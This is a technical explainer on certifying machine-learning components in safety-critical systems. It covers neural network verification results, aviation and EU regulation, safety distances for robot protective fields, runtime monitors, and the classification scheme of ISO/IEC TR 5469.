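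The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. However, the properties are much weaker. Like the robustness certificates suggested for railways, they require only that the classification of a particular photograph stay the same when some or all of its pixels change slightly. The competition also includes an object detector from the same family as SMIRK's, but the detector's designers replaced its main part with a much smaller network and shrank the images to 52 by 52 pixels.

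Developers can train networks so that such proofs become easier, but this lowers accuracy. One network in the competition classifies 84% of small test images correctly. For 66% of the images, a tool can also prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network trained to tolerate changes four times larger, ordinary accuracy is 57% and the provable share is 35%. Across six such networks, the winning tool ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 checks, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

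The tools also make mistakes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 checks and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-place tool gave 94 such answers, and an unfinished newcomer gave 955. In the railway standard's terms, a verifier is a T2 tool, because a false "proved" can hide a defect. As with machine-checked proofs of ordinary software, a separate checker could catch such errors if the tool also wrote out its proof. Ladner and colleagues want to require this eventually, but so far it works mainly on smaller problems. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) used a proof-writing tool on six sets of problems, including ACAS Xu. These sets included every competition benchmark the tool could reasonably handle.

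Proofs about a complete loop are harder because errors accumulate. At each step the tool calculates a region that is certain to contain the aircraft but is always somewhat too large. If the region grew by an unnecessary 5% at every step, after 50 steps it would be more than 11 times as wide as necessary, and it might then include a collision that can't happen.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this error by analysing the network and the vehicle's motion together, and by dividing the problem further where the estimate is too loose. They tested their program, CLIPPER, on twelve control problems of 10 to 50 steps. The safety requirement holds in eight, and CLIPPER proved it in six. It reached no conclusion for a quadrotor drone and a docking spacecraft. No other tool in the comparison solved a problem that CLIPPER did not. Akinwande and colleagues still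 call scalability the central obstacle, because current tools can't handle the networks and motion of realistic autonomous vehicles.

For now, proofs are most useful for small networks with meaningful inputs. Aerospace companies have such networks. Collins Aerospace, for example, supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. One property to check is that the estimate moves in the expected direction when a reading changes.

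### Aviation rules for machine learning

Aviation's software standards, like the railway's, call for engineers to trace requirements down to lines of code. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on machine learning. Its first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), described concerns about applying the existing standards and outlined what a new one would need.

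The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has meanwhile developed a process called learning assurance. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA's version is a W, because training adds another descent and ascent in the middle. Aviation Today (2021) describes a 136-page report on its later stages, which cover putting the trained model into operation and verifying it again. For a system like ACAS Xu, the process might look like this:

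1. Engineers state the distances and speeds the system must handle and the properties it must have.
2. They check that the training data, here the table, are correct and cover that range.
3. They train the networks and verify them, using proofs where possible.
4. They convert the networks to run on the aircraft's computer.
5. They verify the converted version, because less precise arithmetic could swap two advisories with nearly equal scores.
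6. They test the complete system against the original requirements.

Proofs like those from Reluplex belong mainly in steps 3 and 5. Engineers would have to discover the turn into the path of an intruder approaching from behind during step 6 or the safety analysis of the whole aircraft, so a regulator can't accept the proofs alone.

EASA began turning this into rules with NPA 2025-07, a proposal it published on 10 November 2025, according to Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the public had three months to comment. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). It contains general requirements on assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to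 apply these requirements to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

The joint committee's main standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to give detailed guidance on developing aircraft systems with machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American aviation authority, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. It is unclear whether the committee met that date.

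The existing certification rules and software standards therefore remain in force. In a paper prepared for a September meeting, EASA (2026) still listed NPA 2025-07 alongside a "proposed" third issue of its AI guidance. Developers can use these two texts to prepare, but following them does not yet guarantee approval.

The new texts also do not cover some applications. Levels 1 and 2 exclude systems that decide and act largely on their own, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, needs separate work. *WG-114*, the EUROCAE committee's web page, lists an analysis of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027. That gap would not affect the ACAS Xu networks, because they learned from a finished table. But an unmanned aircraft that carried out their advisories without a pilot's approval would probably go beyond Level 2.

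## A factory robot with a separate protective function

A network that plans a robot arm's movements from camera images is far too large for proofs like those for ACAS Xu. In a factory, engineers can often avoid needing such a proof by designing the robot so that nobody's safety depends on the network.

Suppose a robot arm moves parts from a bin to a conveyor, and a learned planner decides how the arm moves. A laser scanner near the floor sweeps the area around it. When something enters a set zone, called the protective field, a safety controller cuts power to the motors and the brakes stop the arm. The scanner, controller and brakes are ordinary safety equipment with no learned parts.

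### Why the planner needs no SIL

The hazardous event is a moving arm hitting a person. The safety function stops the arm before anyone can reach it, and its SIL applies to the whole chain from scanner to brakes. When engineers set that level, they don't rely on the planner to reduce the risk. They assume the arm is moving dangerously whenever someone walks in, and the planner can't perform worse than that.

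Suppose the company tolerates one such injury in 1,000 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If people approach the arm many times a day, a failed protective function will soon lead to an injury, so the function may have no more than about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That is at the strict end of SIL 2, and engineers can buy equipment that meets it. If the company relied on the planner instead, it would have to test the planner for about 26 million hours, according to the formula for failure-free running.

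Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, describe a separate monitoring function as one of the most popular safety measures. The learned component no longer counts as safety-related, and the monitoring function must meet the SIL that the component would have needed. They also consider running three or more differently designed learned components side by side. But they know of hardly any accepted way to lower the SIL required of each one, so developers might have to meet the original SIL for every component. ISO/IEC TR 5469 assigns usage level D, its least demanding, to a learned component that is fully separated from the safety function.

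The planner is exempt only for hazards that the protective function covers. If it could swing the arm fast enough to throw a part across the hall, stopping the arm when someone approaches would not help. The engineers would need a fence or a separate limit on the arm's speed.

### Independence and a safe way to stop

The protective function must work whatever the planner does. Morikawa and Matsubara require an analysis of failures that could disable the planner and the protective function at once, and of failures that could spread from one to the other. Some links are easy to find, such as a shared computer or a network connection through which the planner could change the scanner's settings. Others are physical. For example, the planner might direct the robot to put a large box in front of the scanner, blocking its view.

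The planner also affects how long the arm takes to stop, because it controls how fast the arm moves and what it carries. Engineers therefore have to calculate the stopping time for the highest speed and heaviest load the arm can handle, or limit both with equipment that the planner can't override.

Finally, the robot must be safe once it has stopped. An arm with its brakes on usually is, but a magnetic gripper that drops a 20 kg casting when the power fails creates a new hazard. The gripper would need a separate power supply or a mechanical catch.

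### How far away the field must begin

The arm must stop before a person who has entered the field can touch it. Under the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, the minimum distance S was:

S = K × T + C

K is the person's speed, T is the total time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far someone can reach past the edge of the field before the scanner detects them. For a horizontal field, C was 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the field's height above the floor. With a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, a stopping time of 0.4 s and a field 200 mm above the floor:

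- distance walked before the arm stops: 1,600 × 0.4 = 640 mm
- allowance for reach: 1,200 − 0.4 × 200 = 1,120 mm
- minimum distance: 640 + 1,120 = 1,760 mm

The current edition dates from November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives its formula:

S = K × T + D + Z

D (written with the subscript DS in the standard) replaces the old allowance for reach. Z is a new term for measurement errors and similar uncertainties. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers, gives D as 1,200 mm for a person who bends forward and reaches over a horizontal field. Its example uses 50 mm for Z to cover uncertainty about the person's position. With these values the distance is 640 + 1,200 + 50 = 1,890 mm, so a field that begins 1,760 mm away is 130 mm too close.

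A heavier load makes the arm harder to stop. Suppose the scanner and controller take 0.1 s to respond and the arm then needs 0.3 s to stop. If the brakes apply the same force but a heavier load increases the arm's inertia by half, braking takes 0.45 s:

| Situation | Total stopping time | Distance walked | Minimum distance, 2010 edition | Minimum distance, current edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 0.40 s | 640 mm | 1,760 mm | 1,890 mm |
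| Inertia increased by half | 0.55 s | 880 mm | 2,000 mm | 2,130 mm |
| Worn brakes, braking time doubled | 0.70 s | 1,120 mm | 2,240 mm | 2,370 mm |

Every extra tenth of a second adds 160 mm to the required distance. If the brakes wore out and the field still began at 1,890 mm, a person could be 770 mm from the danger zone when the robot stopped, which is less than the 850 mm that DGUV allows for a person's outstretched arm. Pilz says that engineers who measure the stopping time must use the longest of ten results.

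The formula also has limits. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Positioning of safeguards* (2024) does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 or over. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 1,600 mm in the 0.4 s before the arm stopped, and would then be only 290 mm from the danger zone.

People can also crawl under the field. In DGUV's tests of 43 schoolchildren, 41 could get under a field 300 mm above the floor, but only one could at 200 mm. The current edition sets 200 mm as the normal limit for detecting a whole person and allows 300 mm only if a risk assessment supports it.

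A sensor that detects smaller objects can save floor space. DGUV calculates the distance for a three-dimensional field around a robot that stops in 0.3 s. If the sensor can detect only objects at least 70 mm wide, an arm may pass through undetected, so the field must begin 1,450 mm away. A sensor that can detect objects 55 mm wide will detect the upper arm, so 973 mm is enough.

For a robot on wheels, Pilz adds a term for the distance the machine covers before it stops, including any acceleration while the safety controller is still responding. A platform moving at 1 metre per second that responds in 0.1 s and brakes evenly for 0.3 s travels 250 mm before it stops. Allowing for acceleration matters with a learned planner, which might speed up the platform just as a person steps into the field.

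### Monitors and back-up controllers

The scanner and its controller are a simple runtime monitor, a separate function that watches a component in operation and limits or overrides it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes several others. A monitor can check a learned component's outputs or, like SMIRK's out-of-distribution check, its inputs. When it detects a problem, it can cut the power or switch to a simpler, conventionally developed controller. That controller may be slow and inefficient, since it only has to keep the machine safe.

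In another design, called a safety cage, the monitor lets the learned component's commands through only if they are within a safe range. If the range is too narrow, the limits largely determine what the machine does, and the learned component adds little.

The monitor also has to act early enough. Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse truck towards the edge of a loading dock. The truck's top speed is 2 metres per second, it brakes at 2 m/s², and the monitor needs 0.2 s to apply the brakes:

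- distance covered before braking begins: 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m
- braking distance: 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.0 m
- latest point at which the monitor can step in: 1.4 m from the edge

At a steady 1 metre per second, braking at 0.45 m is enough. A monitor that recalculates this distance from the current speed restricts the learned controller less than one that always brakes at 1.4 m. For machines with more complicated motion, control engineers use mathematical limits called barrier functions, which mark the conditions from which a conventional controller can still keep the machine safe. In both cases, the sensors that measure speed and position become part of the safety function and must meet its SIL.

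According to the same text, the monitor may itself be a learned component, but developers then have to justify its independence from the component it monitors, because two networks may make the same mistakes.

### Needless stops and high speeds

A protective field that often stops the robot unnecessarily tempts people to disable it. In a DGUV experiment, 20 people worked at a real turntable beside a virtual robot with an invisible protective field. They entered a spherical field significantly less often than a box-shaped one, which was larger and had corners that stuck out into their path. A warning zone in front of the field also helped. Some people kept well away, while DGUV found that others accept interruptions if they don't lose much time. DGUV recommends fitting the field closely to the danger zone, partly to reduce the incentive to bypass it.

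Occasional bypassing cancels the benefit of good equipment. If staff disable the protective field during one shift in a hundred, it is unavailable 1% of the time. For a function used on demand, that would put it in the SIL 1 band even with a perfect scanner.

A learned planner can reduce the number of stops by slowing the arm or moving it away as someone approaches. The planner still needs no SIL, as long as the scanner stops the arm whenever the planner fails to slow it or move it away. ISO 13855 also describes a safety function that keeps people at a safe distance by changing the machine's speed or path. If engineers rely on the planner instead of the stop to keep people at a safe distance, the planner becomes part of the safety function.

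Fast-moving vehicles are harder to protect this way. A car at 100 km/h that responds in 0.4 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 66 m to stop. A separate monitor would have to identify obstacles reliably at that distance, which usually requires another learned detector. Stopping is also a poor safe state on a motorway, where other cars may hit the vehicle from behind.

### Sensors that must recognise people

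A laser scanner reacts to anything solid, which is acceptable around a robot arm, where the floor is normally empty. A mobile robot in a warehouse aisle would hardly move if it stopped for every pallet, so its operator wants it to stop for people and drive around pallets. This usually requires a learned detector. The safety function then depends on that detector, so the SIL again applies to a learned component.

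The sensors named in ISO 13855 include light curtains, laser scanners and two types of camera system. They detect that something is in the field without having to identify it. Manufacturers can specify the size of test piece that such a sensor detects anywhere in the field and the time within which it responds. For whole bodies, the test piece can be up to 200 mm in diameter. No test piece can represent everyone a learned detector may encounter, in every posture and type of clothing.

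A SIL certificate for an AI camera could therefore cover much less than a buyer expects. It might apply only to the processor, to the software that runs the network, or to a conventional distance measurement in the same housing. Such a certificate would not show how often the network misses a person. It is unclear whether any product on the market has a SIL certificate for learned recognition itself. A buyer should check that the certificate names the detection of people as the safety function and states the conditions, such as lighting and distance, under which it applies.

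Assessors also lack an agreed basis for such a certificate. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI, was still a draft when the firm Reynolds & Moore (2026) presented it in a webinar on 30 June.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged robot can't be made safe simply by cutting its power. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. If a rigid robot 1.7 m tall toppled over, pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). Real robots bend as they fall, so this figure is rough, but anyone within about 1.7 m could be hit. The distance formula can't simply be extended to falling robots, because ISO 13855 excludes hazards from falling under gravity.

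A safer response would be for the robot to crouch or sit down under control. Its motors, battery and balance controller would have to keep working throughout the movement, which makes them part of the safety function. If the balance controller were a learned component, it would again need a SIL. A mechanical support, such as a wheeled base or an overhead cable, avoids this but removes much of the reason for using legs.

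Standards for these robots are at an early stage. According to the proposal for the ISO standard, published by the British trade association MTA, no ISO safety standard for such industrial robots existed or was in development. The ISO text has since reached the committee draft stage, and DIN lists a European version that began in January 2026. The ISO standard applies only to workplaces closed to the public, and a second part will cover installing the robots for particular tasks. For homes and public places, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is already a final draft and will replace a 2014 standard.

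None of five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots had been published when a guide for Robot Magazine reviewed them, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a September summary. A study group of the engineering association IEEE has proposed a framework for future standards. According to The Robot Report, the framework covers classification, stability, including what a robot does when it falls, and interaction with people. The research has similar gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer with standards.

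China is moving faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported in October that the country's market regulator had approved six national standards for humanoid robots, including one on how they perceive their surroundings. The government has also drafted a plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that China has more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world total, and wants to be able to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000 units. The plan covers testing, interfaces and ethics as well as safety, so the number of standards is a poor measure of how well they will protect people near a falling robot.

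### What European law requires

European law gives manufacturers another reason to keep learned components out of safety functions. The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. Before sale, an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, even if the manufacturer has followed a recognised standard. An outside body must also assess such systems when they are built into a machine, but it doesn't have to assess the rest of the machine.

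A learned person detector could therefore need outside assessment, while a planner behind a conventional scanner would not fall into this category. The wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers a network that developers freeze after training, because the network came from machine learning but its behaviour no longer evolves in use.

The Regulation also restricts the planner. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must never make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Engineers can meet the movement requirement with a conventional limit on the arm's range, which is again a separate protective function.

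The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of requirements for AI safety components in machines. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, most of the Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write the corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can show compliance using those adopted under the AI Act.

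The amendment also redefines "safety component". A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for convenience or better performance, with no bearing on safety, does not qualify. A learned person detector clearly qualifies. A planner whose mistakes only stop the arm probably does not, but the definition doesn't specify whether other safeguards count when judging the effects of a failure. If they don't, the planner could qualify, because without the scanner a bad movement could injure someone.

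Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the removal of machinery from the AI Act's main regime, because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards once did. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk body, notes that the change is meant to reorganise the obligations, not abolish them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The AI Act's rules for other products also apply from August 2028, a year later than originally planned, so the removal did not itself cause a delay. But for the first 18 months of the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers of learned safety components will have to meet its general safety requirements without the detailed rules on AI.

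## ISO/IEC TR 5469: a general scheme for AI in safety functions

Safety standards in other industries derive from IEC 61508, so guidance on AI there could have served all of them. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, explains that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI and that the revision then under way was not due to add any. Experts from SC 65A, the IEC committee for functional safety, therefore worked with SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, on a document to bridge the two fields. ISO and IEC published it in January 2024 as the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

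ISO/IEC TR 5469 justifies its scheme with a short history of functional safety, which the Bureau of Indian Standards text reproduces. Engineers concentrated first on random hardware failures and then, as software became dominant, on systematic ones. With machine learning, developers start less from a specification and more from observed data, and the data determine what the function does. The report concludes that engineers therefore need more measures against systematic failures, aimed at data and training as well as design, but it does not add a third kind of failure.

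A technical report gives information and sets no requirements, so developers can't comply with it or violate it. Ladkin points out that courts and other outsiders still read such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice. TR 5469 covers only protective functions and offers no method for using AI to make a design inherently safe or to inform users.

### Usage levels and technology classes

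ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes three uses of AI. A learned component can be part of a safety function. A conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that AI controls, as the laser scanner does around a robot arm with a learned planner. Engineers can also use AI to develop a safety function, for instance to write its code.

Six usage levels describe the AI's influence on safety more closely:

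| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system; can make decisions automatically | A network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system; makes no automatic decisions | A network that looks for wear in a shutdown valve |
| B1 | Used only in development; the resulting function can decide automatically | A language model that writes braking software |
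| B2 | Used only in development; the resulting function makes no automatic decisions | A language model that writes software for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A planner that slows a robot when people approach, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so well that it has no effect on it | A program on another computer that schedules deliveries |

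The B levels in TR 5469 don't match the railway standard's tool classes. Under the railway standard, a language model that only writes tests for an emergency brake is a T2 tool, while one that writes the brake's code is T3. Both would probably be at level B1 under TR 5469.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can find additional methods to achieve the properties they need. For Class III, no adequate methods are known.

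The class applies to each element of a system, not to the whole system. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. A simple linear formula is usually Class I if engineers chose its parameters from what they know about the application. A learned formula can also become Class I if engineers can extract a rule from it, understand the rule and validate it. A new verification method could later move a technology from Class III to Class II.

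The level and the class together determine what to do:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Apply those concepts and add suitable requirements | No suitable set of methods known in January 2024 |
| D | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Same | Same |

At levels A1 to C, the AI must finish learning before it goes into use, but at level D it may keep learning in service.

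The original table has a separate row for each level, but the entries for levels A1 to C are the same. A Class II network that triggers the brakes needs "an appropriate set of requirements", and so does one that only affects how often the brakes have to act. The table does not include the SIL. The committees expect the methods to differ with the application and the level, but leave each project to work out how.

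For Class II they do suggest how to examine the test data. Developers check that every hazardous situation from the risk analysis appears in the data, that the data cover the reasonable variations of each situation, that there are enough data, and that results stay stable when an input changes in ways that should not matter. An annex scales the effort to the risk. For moderate requirements, the data should include every pair of conditions, such as rain with a child, and for higher requirements possibly every group of three. In the earlier pedestrian example with 2,400 combinations, covering all the pairs takes at least 30 test cases, and covering all the groups of three takes at least 150.

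The boundary between levels C and D can be hard to draw. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak's size and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before an emergency shutdown becomes necessary. An independent conventional system still shuts down the refuelling when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. Flehmig and colleagues assign level D because the AI cannot interfere with that shutdown.

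But the AI is meant to make shutdowns rarer, and the committees' own example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A Class II network at level C would have to meet additional requirements and could not learn in service. Neither restriction applies at level D, which gives developers a reason to prefer that classification.

### Classifying a warehouse robot

Annex B of TR 5469 applies the scheme to a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras and a neural network help to stop the robot when something gets too close. The classification proceeds as follows:

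1. **Separate the safety functions from the rest.** Navigation and communication with the fleet computer belong to the application. Emergency stop, protective stop and speed limitation belong to the safety system, and only the protective stop uses machine learning.
2. **Find the learned part.** The network turns camera images into a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever appears at each point. Conventional software converts this into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and tells the motor to stop.
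3. **Choose the usage level.** The network is part of a safety function and its output can stop the robot without a person's approval, so the level is A1.
4. **List the properties the network needs.** These include a clear specification, a way to verify performance, tolerance of disturbed images and reliable operation in warehouses unlike those in the training data.
5. **Assign the properties to stages.** The committees divide an AI system's operation into acquiring data, learning from them and producing outputs. Verification, for example, concerns the last two.
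6. **Find methods and acceptance criteria for each property.** To verify the outputs, engineers define a correct depth image, state the range of inputs to test, and measure errors per pixel, per image and over whole sequences. They also decide in advance when they have tested enough.
7. **Choose the class.** If suitable methods exist for every property, the network is Class II.

The network in this example measures distance, which makes the task easier because engineers can check a distance with a tape measure and don't need to define what a person looks like. They can also add a margin for error. If the network may overestimate distances by up to 10% and the robot must react to anything within 2 metres, the engineers set the limit to 2.2 metres. This margin does not help if the network fails to detect an object, such as a thin pole.

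The annex works through step 6 only for verifying the outputs, and the committees then state that the same analysis succeeds for the other properties. They give no error rate or SIL, so Class II means that methods exist but doesn't establish that the robot is safe enough.

The annex's other example, a network that processes camera images in a car, is also Class II at level A1. For specifying a pedestrian's appearance, the annex lists selecting images by hand and active learning, in which the training process picks out the images most worth labelling. Two people label each image independently, and a third checks a random 10%. This can reduce labelling errors, but it doesn't answer Salay and colleagues' objection that a finite set of images may leave out the rare cases that matter most. The railway committee was not confident that any technique could solve such problems for trained software,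 which would suggest Class III under TR 5469's definitions. Two groups of experts can therefore put similar networks in different classes, depending on how much they expect of the available methods.

### Which software techniques carry over

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, lists its recommended techniques in tables, and Annex A of TR 5469 assesses each one. Formally the annex covers only Class I elements, but many of its comments also concern learned models. Of the 27 techniques for software architecture, the committees reject one, leave two under review and accept the other 24, some with conditions.

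| Technique | Committees' assessment |
|---|---|
| Error-detecting codes | Apply as they do to other software |
| Independent monitor | Applies; if the monitor is also learned, its training data should differ too |
| Graceful degradation | Applies when the network becomes less certain of its output |
| Impact analysis before a change | Applies; developers should plan in advance which events will lead to a new model |
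| Limits on module size | Need a new measure, such as the number of units, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Certified tools | Difficult for the software that trains a model; possible for the program that converts it for use |
| Coding standards | Apply to the libraries; very difficult to apply to the model |
| Stateless design, where a program keeps little or no information from one step to the next | Not appropriate |

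The annex doesn't explain why it rejects stateless design, and the rejection is puzzling. A frozen network that processes each image separately keeps nothing from one image to the next, so it already meets the aim of stateless design. The rejection would make more sense for a network that tracks a person across images.

The annex accepts some techniques too readily. It accepts tracing safety requirements through to the software design without reservation, but according to the main text, training data take the place of individual requirements. Both can be true only if the tracing stops at the network as a whole. The annex is more favourable than Salay and colleagues' count for cars, partly because it also covers the conventional software around the model. Like that count, it does not measure how effective each technique is.

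### Charging the model's errors to the failure budget

In their paper, Braband and Schäbe offer a way to connect a learned component to a SIL, which the classification does not provide. The committees cite the paper as an example of statistical evaluation and would consider such evidence when developers justify Class II or Class III technology.

They charge the errors of the classifier from the railway section to the permitted failure rate. For a SIL 1 function, which may fail in at most 0.1 of demands, they give half of this to hardware and half to the AI, and then divide the AI's share again:

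0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

Here α is the permitted probability of a dangerous misclassification. Developers estimate the mean and the spread from a sample and use a pessimistic bound for each, and γ is the probability that such a bound is wrong.

The smaller the sample, the farther these bounds push the threshold from the mean, and the more often the function stops the machine for something harmless. If the developers knew the mean and spread exactly, they could allot the whole 0.05 to misclassification and set the threshold 1.64 standard deviations from the mean. With 1,000 examples, the threshold has to be about 2.13 estimated standard deviations away, and with 50 examples about 2.85. At SIL 4, the total allowance is 0.0001, so the same division would require 99.99875% confidence in each bound.

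The calculation also depends on using the right kind of model. Braband and Schäbe illustrate this with four sets of points that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four have practically the same averages, spreads and fitted straight line, so no one could tell them apart from these figures alone. The line suits the data in one set, but in another the points follow a curve, and in each of the other two a single unusual point distorts the result.

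A function that acts often needs an hourly rate. Suppose people come close to a robot ten times an hour, and a learned detector misses one person in a thousand:

10 encounters per hour × 0.001 = 0.01 dangerous failures per hour

This is one failure every 100 hours. SIL 2 requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, so the detector's failure rate is 10,000 times too high. If the engineers already assumed that most people would step aside in time when they set the SIL, they can't use the same argument again to reduce the figure.

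The multiplication assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to when people appear. If most encounters take place on the night shift, when the detector misses one person in 200, the rate could approach 0.05 per hour. It also treats each encounter as a single decision, whereas a camera usually takes several images before a person reaches the robot. If one successful detection is enough to stop the robot in time, the result depends on whether the misses are independent:

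| Images of each person | Probability of missing the person in all of them | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
| Two, with independent misses | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Three, with independent misses | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Any number, if a tenth of the misses have a lasting cause | At least 10⁻⁴ | At least 10⁻³ |

With three independent chances, the detector would easily meet SIL 2. But if it misses a tenth of those people because of their clothing, for example, more images of the same clothing won't help. To stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour, fewer than one miss in 10,000 may have a cause that persists across images. SMIRK's tests suggest this is unrealistic, because its detector's misses clustered in successive images.

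A second sensor of a different kind is more likely to detect people the camera misses. To meet the limit, it would have to detect all but one in 10,000 of them. Even then, if steam blinds both sensors in one encounter in 100,000, these cases alone cause 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, a hundred times the limit.

Braband and Schäbe call their example academic and describe two ways to avoid such an assessment. Either the AI has no critical consequences, or a simpler conventional system with the necessary SIL checks its decisions and blocks dangerous ones, like the protective functions in the previous section. For other cases, they challenge researchers to justify a safety-related classifier under a standard such as IEC 61508, given points on a plane that are already sorted into two groups but no information about how the points arose. Each point has only two values, while a camera image has hundreds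 of thousands. They argue that if nobody can do this under assumptions that can be checked in practice, at least some kinds of AI have no place in safety functions.

### Does the scheme fit a system that steers?

Ladkin questions the general view of AI behind TR 5469. He quotes a description in which a model contains knowledge and an algorithm uses it, for instance to make a prediction. The algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, so engineers can often check it with existing methods. This description fits a program that uses a model to classify a medical scan as normal or abnormal.

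It does not suit adaptive control, as in NASA's F-15 experiments, where a network modified the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces. The network is part of the controller, whose commands change how the aircraft moves and therefore the next sensor readings. A wrong command can directly cause an accident, so engineers who treated the controller as a library would overlook the most dangerous part. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 will not adequately address the safety of such controllers.

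The published edition no longer has the wording he quotes. It divides an AI system into a model and its parameters, with most of the knowledge about the task in the parameters. This division fits an adaptive controller better, and his complaint that "algorithm" has no definition is now much weaker. His conclusion still holds, for two other reasons. According to a note in the published text, the diagram of the three stages leaves out feedback loops. Because only level D allows learning in service, a controller that adapts in flight also doesn't fit the scheme unless a separate safety function makes its errors harmless.

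Ladkin would rather ask whether a model's task is precise or vague, whether its answers are accurate, and whether it can give a chain of reasoning for them. In hazard analysis, he also distinguishes a model that answers questions, which has to be accurate only on the questions the system will ask, from an adaptive controller, which has to be accurate everywhere in its operating range. Repeating the training may also cause problems. Ladkin cites research on networks whose decisions depended on the order in which they received the same training data, so an assessor may need a record of that order as well as the data.

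Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) gave their investigation of TR 5469 a blunter title, *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*, and presented it at a conference in Turin that November. Flehmig and colleagues call TR 5469 an initial guide that leaves gaps without recommendations. It has still been useful as a common vocabulary, and according to the British standards body BSI, ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles has already drawn on it.

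### The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

The two committees are now turning the report into a technical specification, which can set requirements. They first planned a single document. The ISO/IEC catalogue shows that they deleted that project on 6 May 2024, and on the same day they registered three new ones:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | Requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-2 | Guidance |
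| ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 | Examples of application |

All three parts cover the same uses of AI as TR 5469. Part 1 is to set requirements for the properties an AI system needs, its risk factors, the development process, the techniques and the architecture. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI unless stated otherwise, gives specific details on machine learning, and includes general advice on how security threats can affect safety.

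Developers will still need the existing standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 3* describes the document as meant to be used alongside them. For the warehouse robot, the hazard analysis and the SIL would still come from IEC 61508 or a machinery standard, and Part 1 would add requirements for the network. An assessor could then point to a requirement that the developer had not met, which is impossible with TR 5469. How much this helps depends on whether Part 1 states what evidence is sufficient at each SIL. If it only requires "appropriate" methods, two assessors could still reach different conclusions about the same network.

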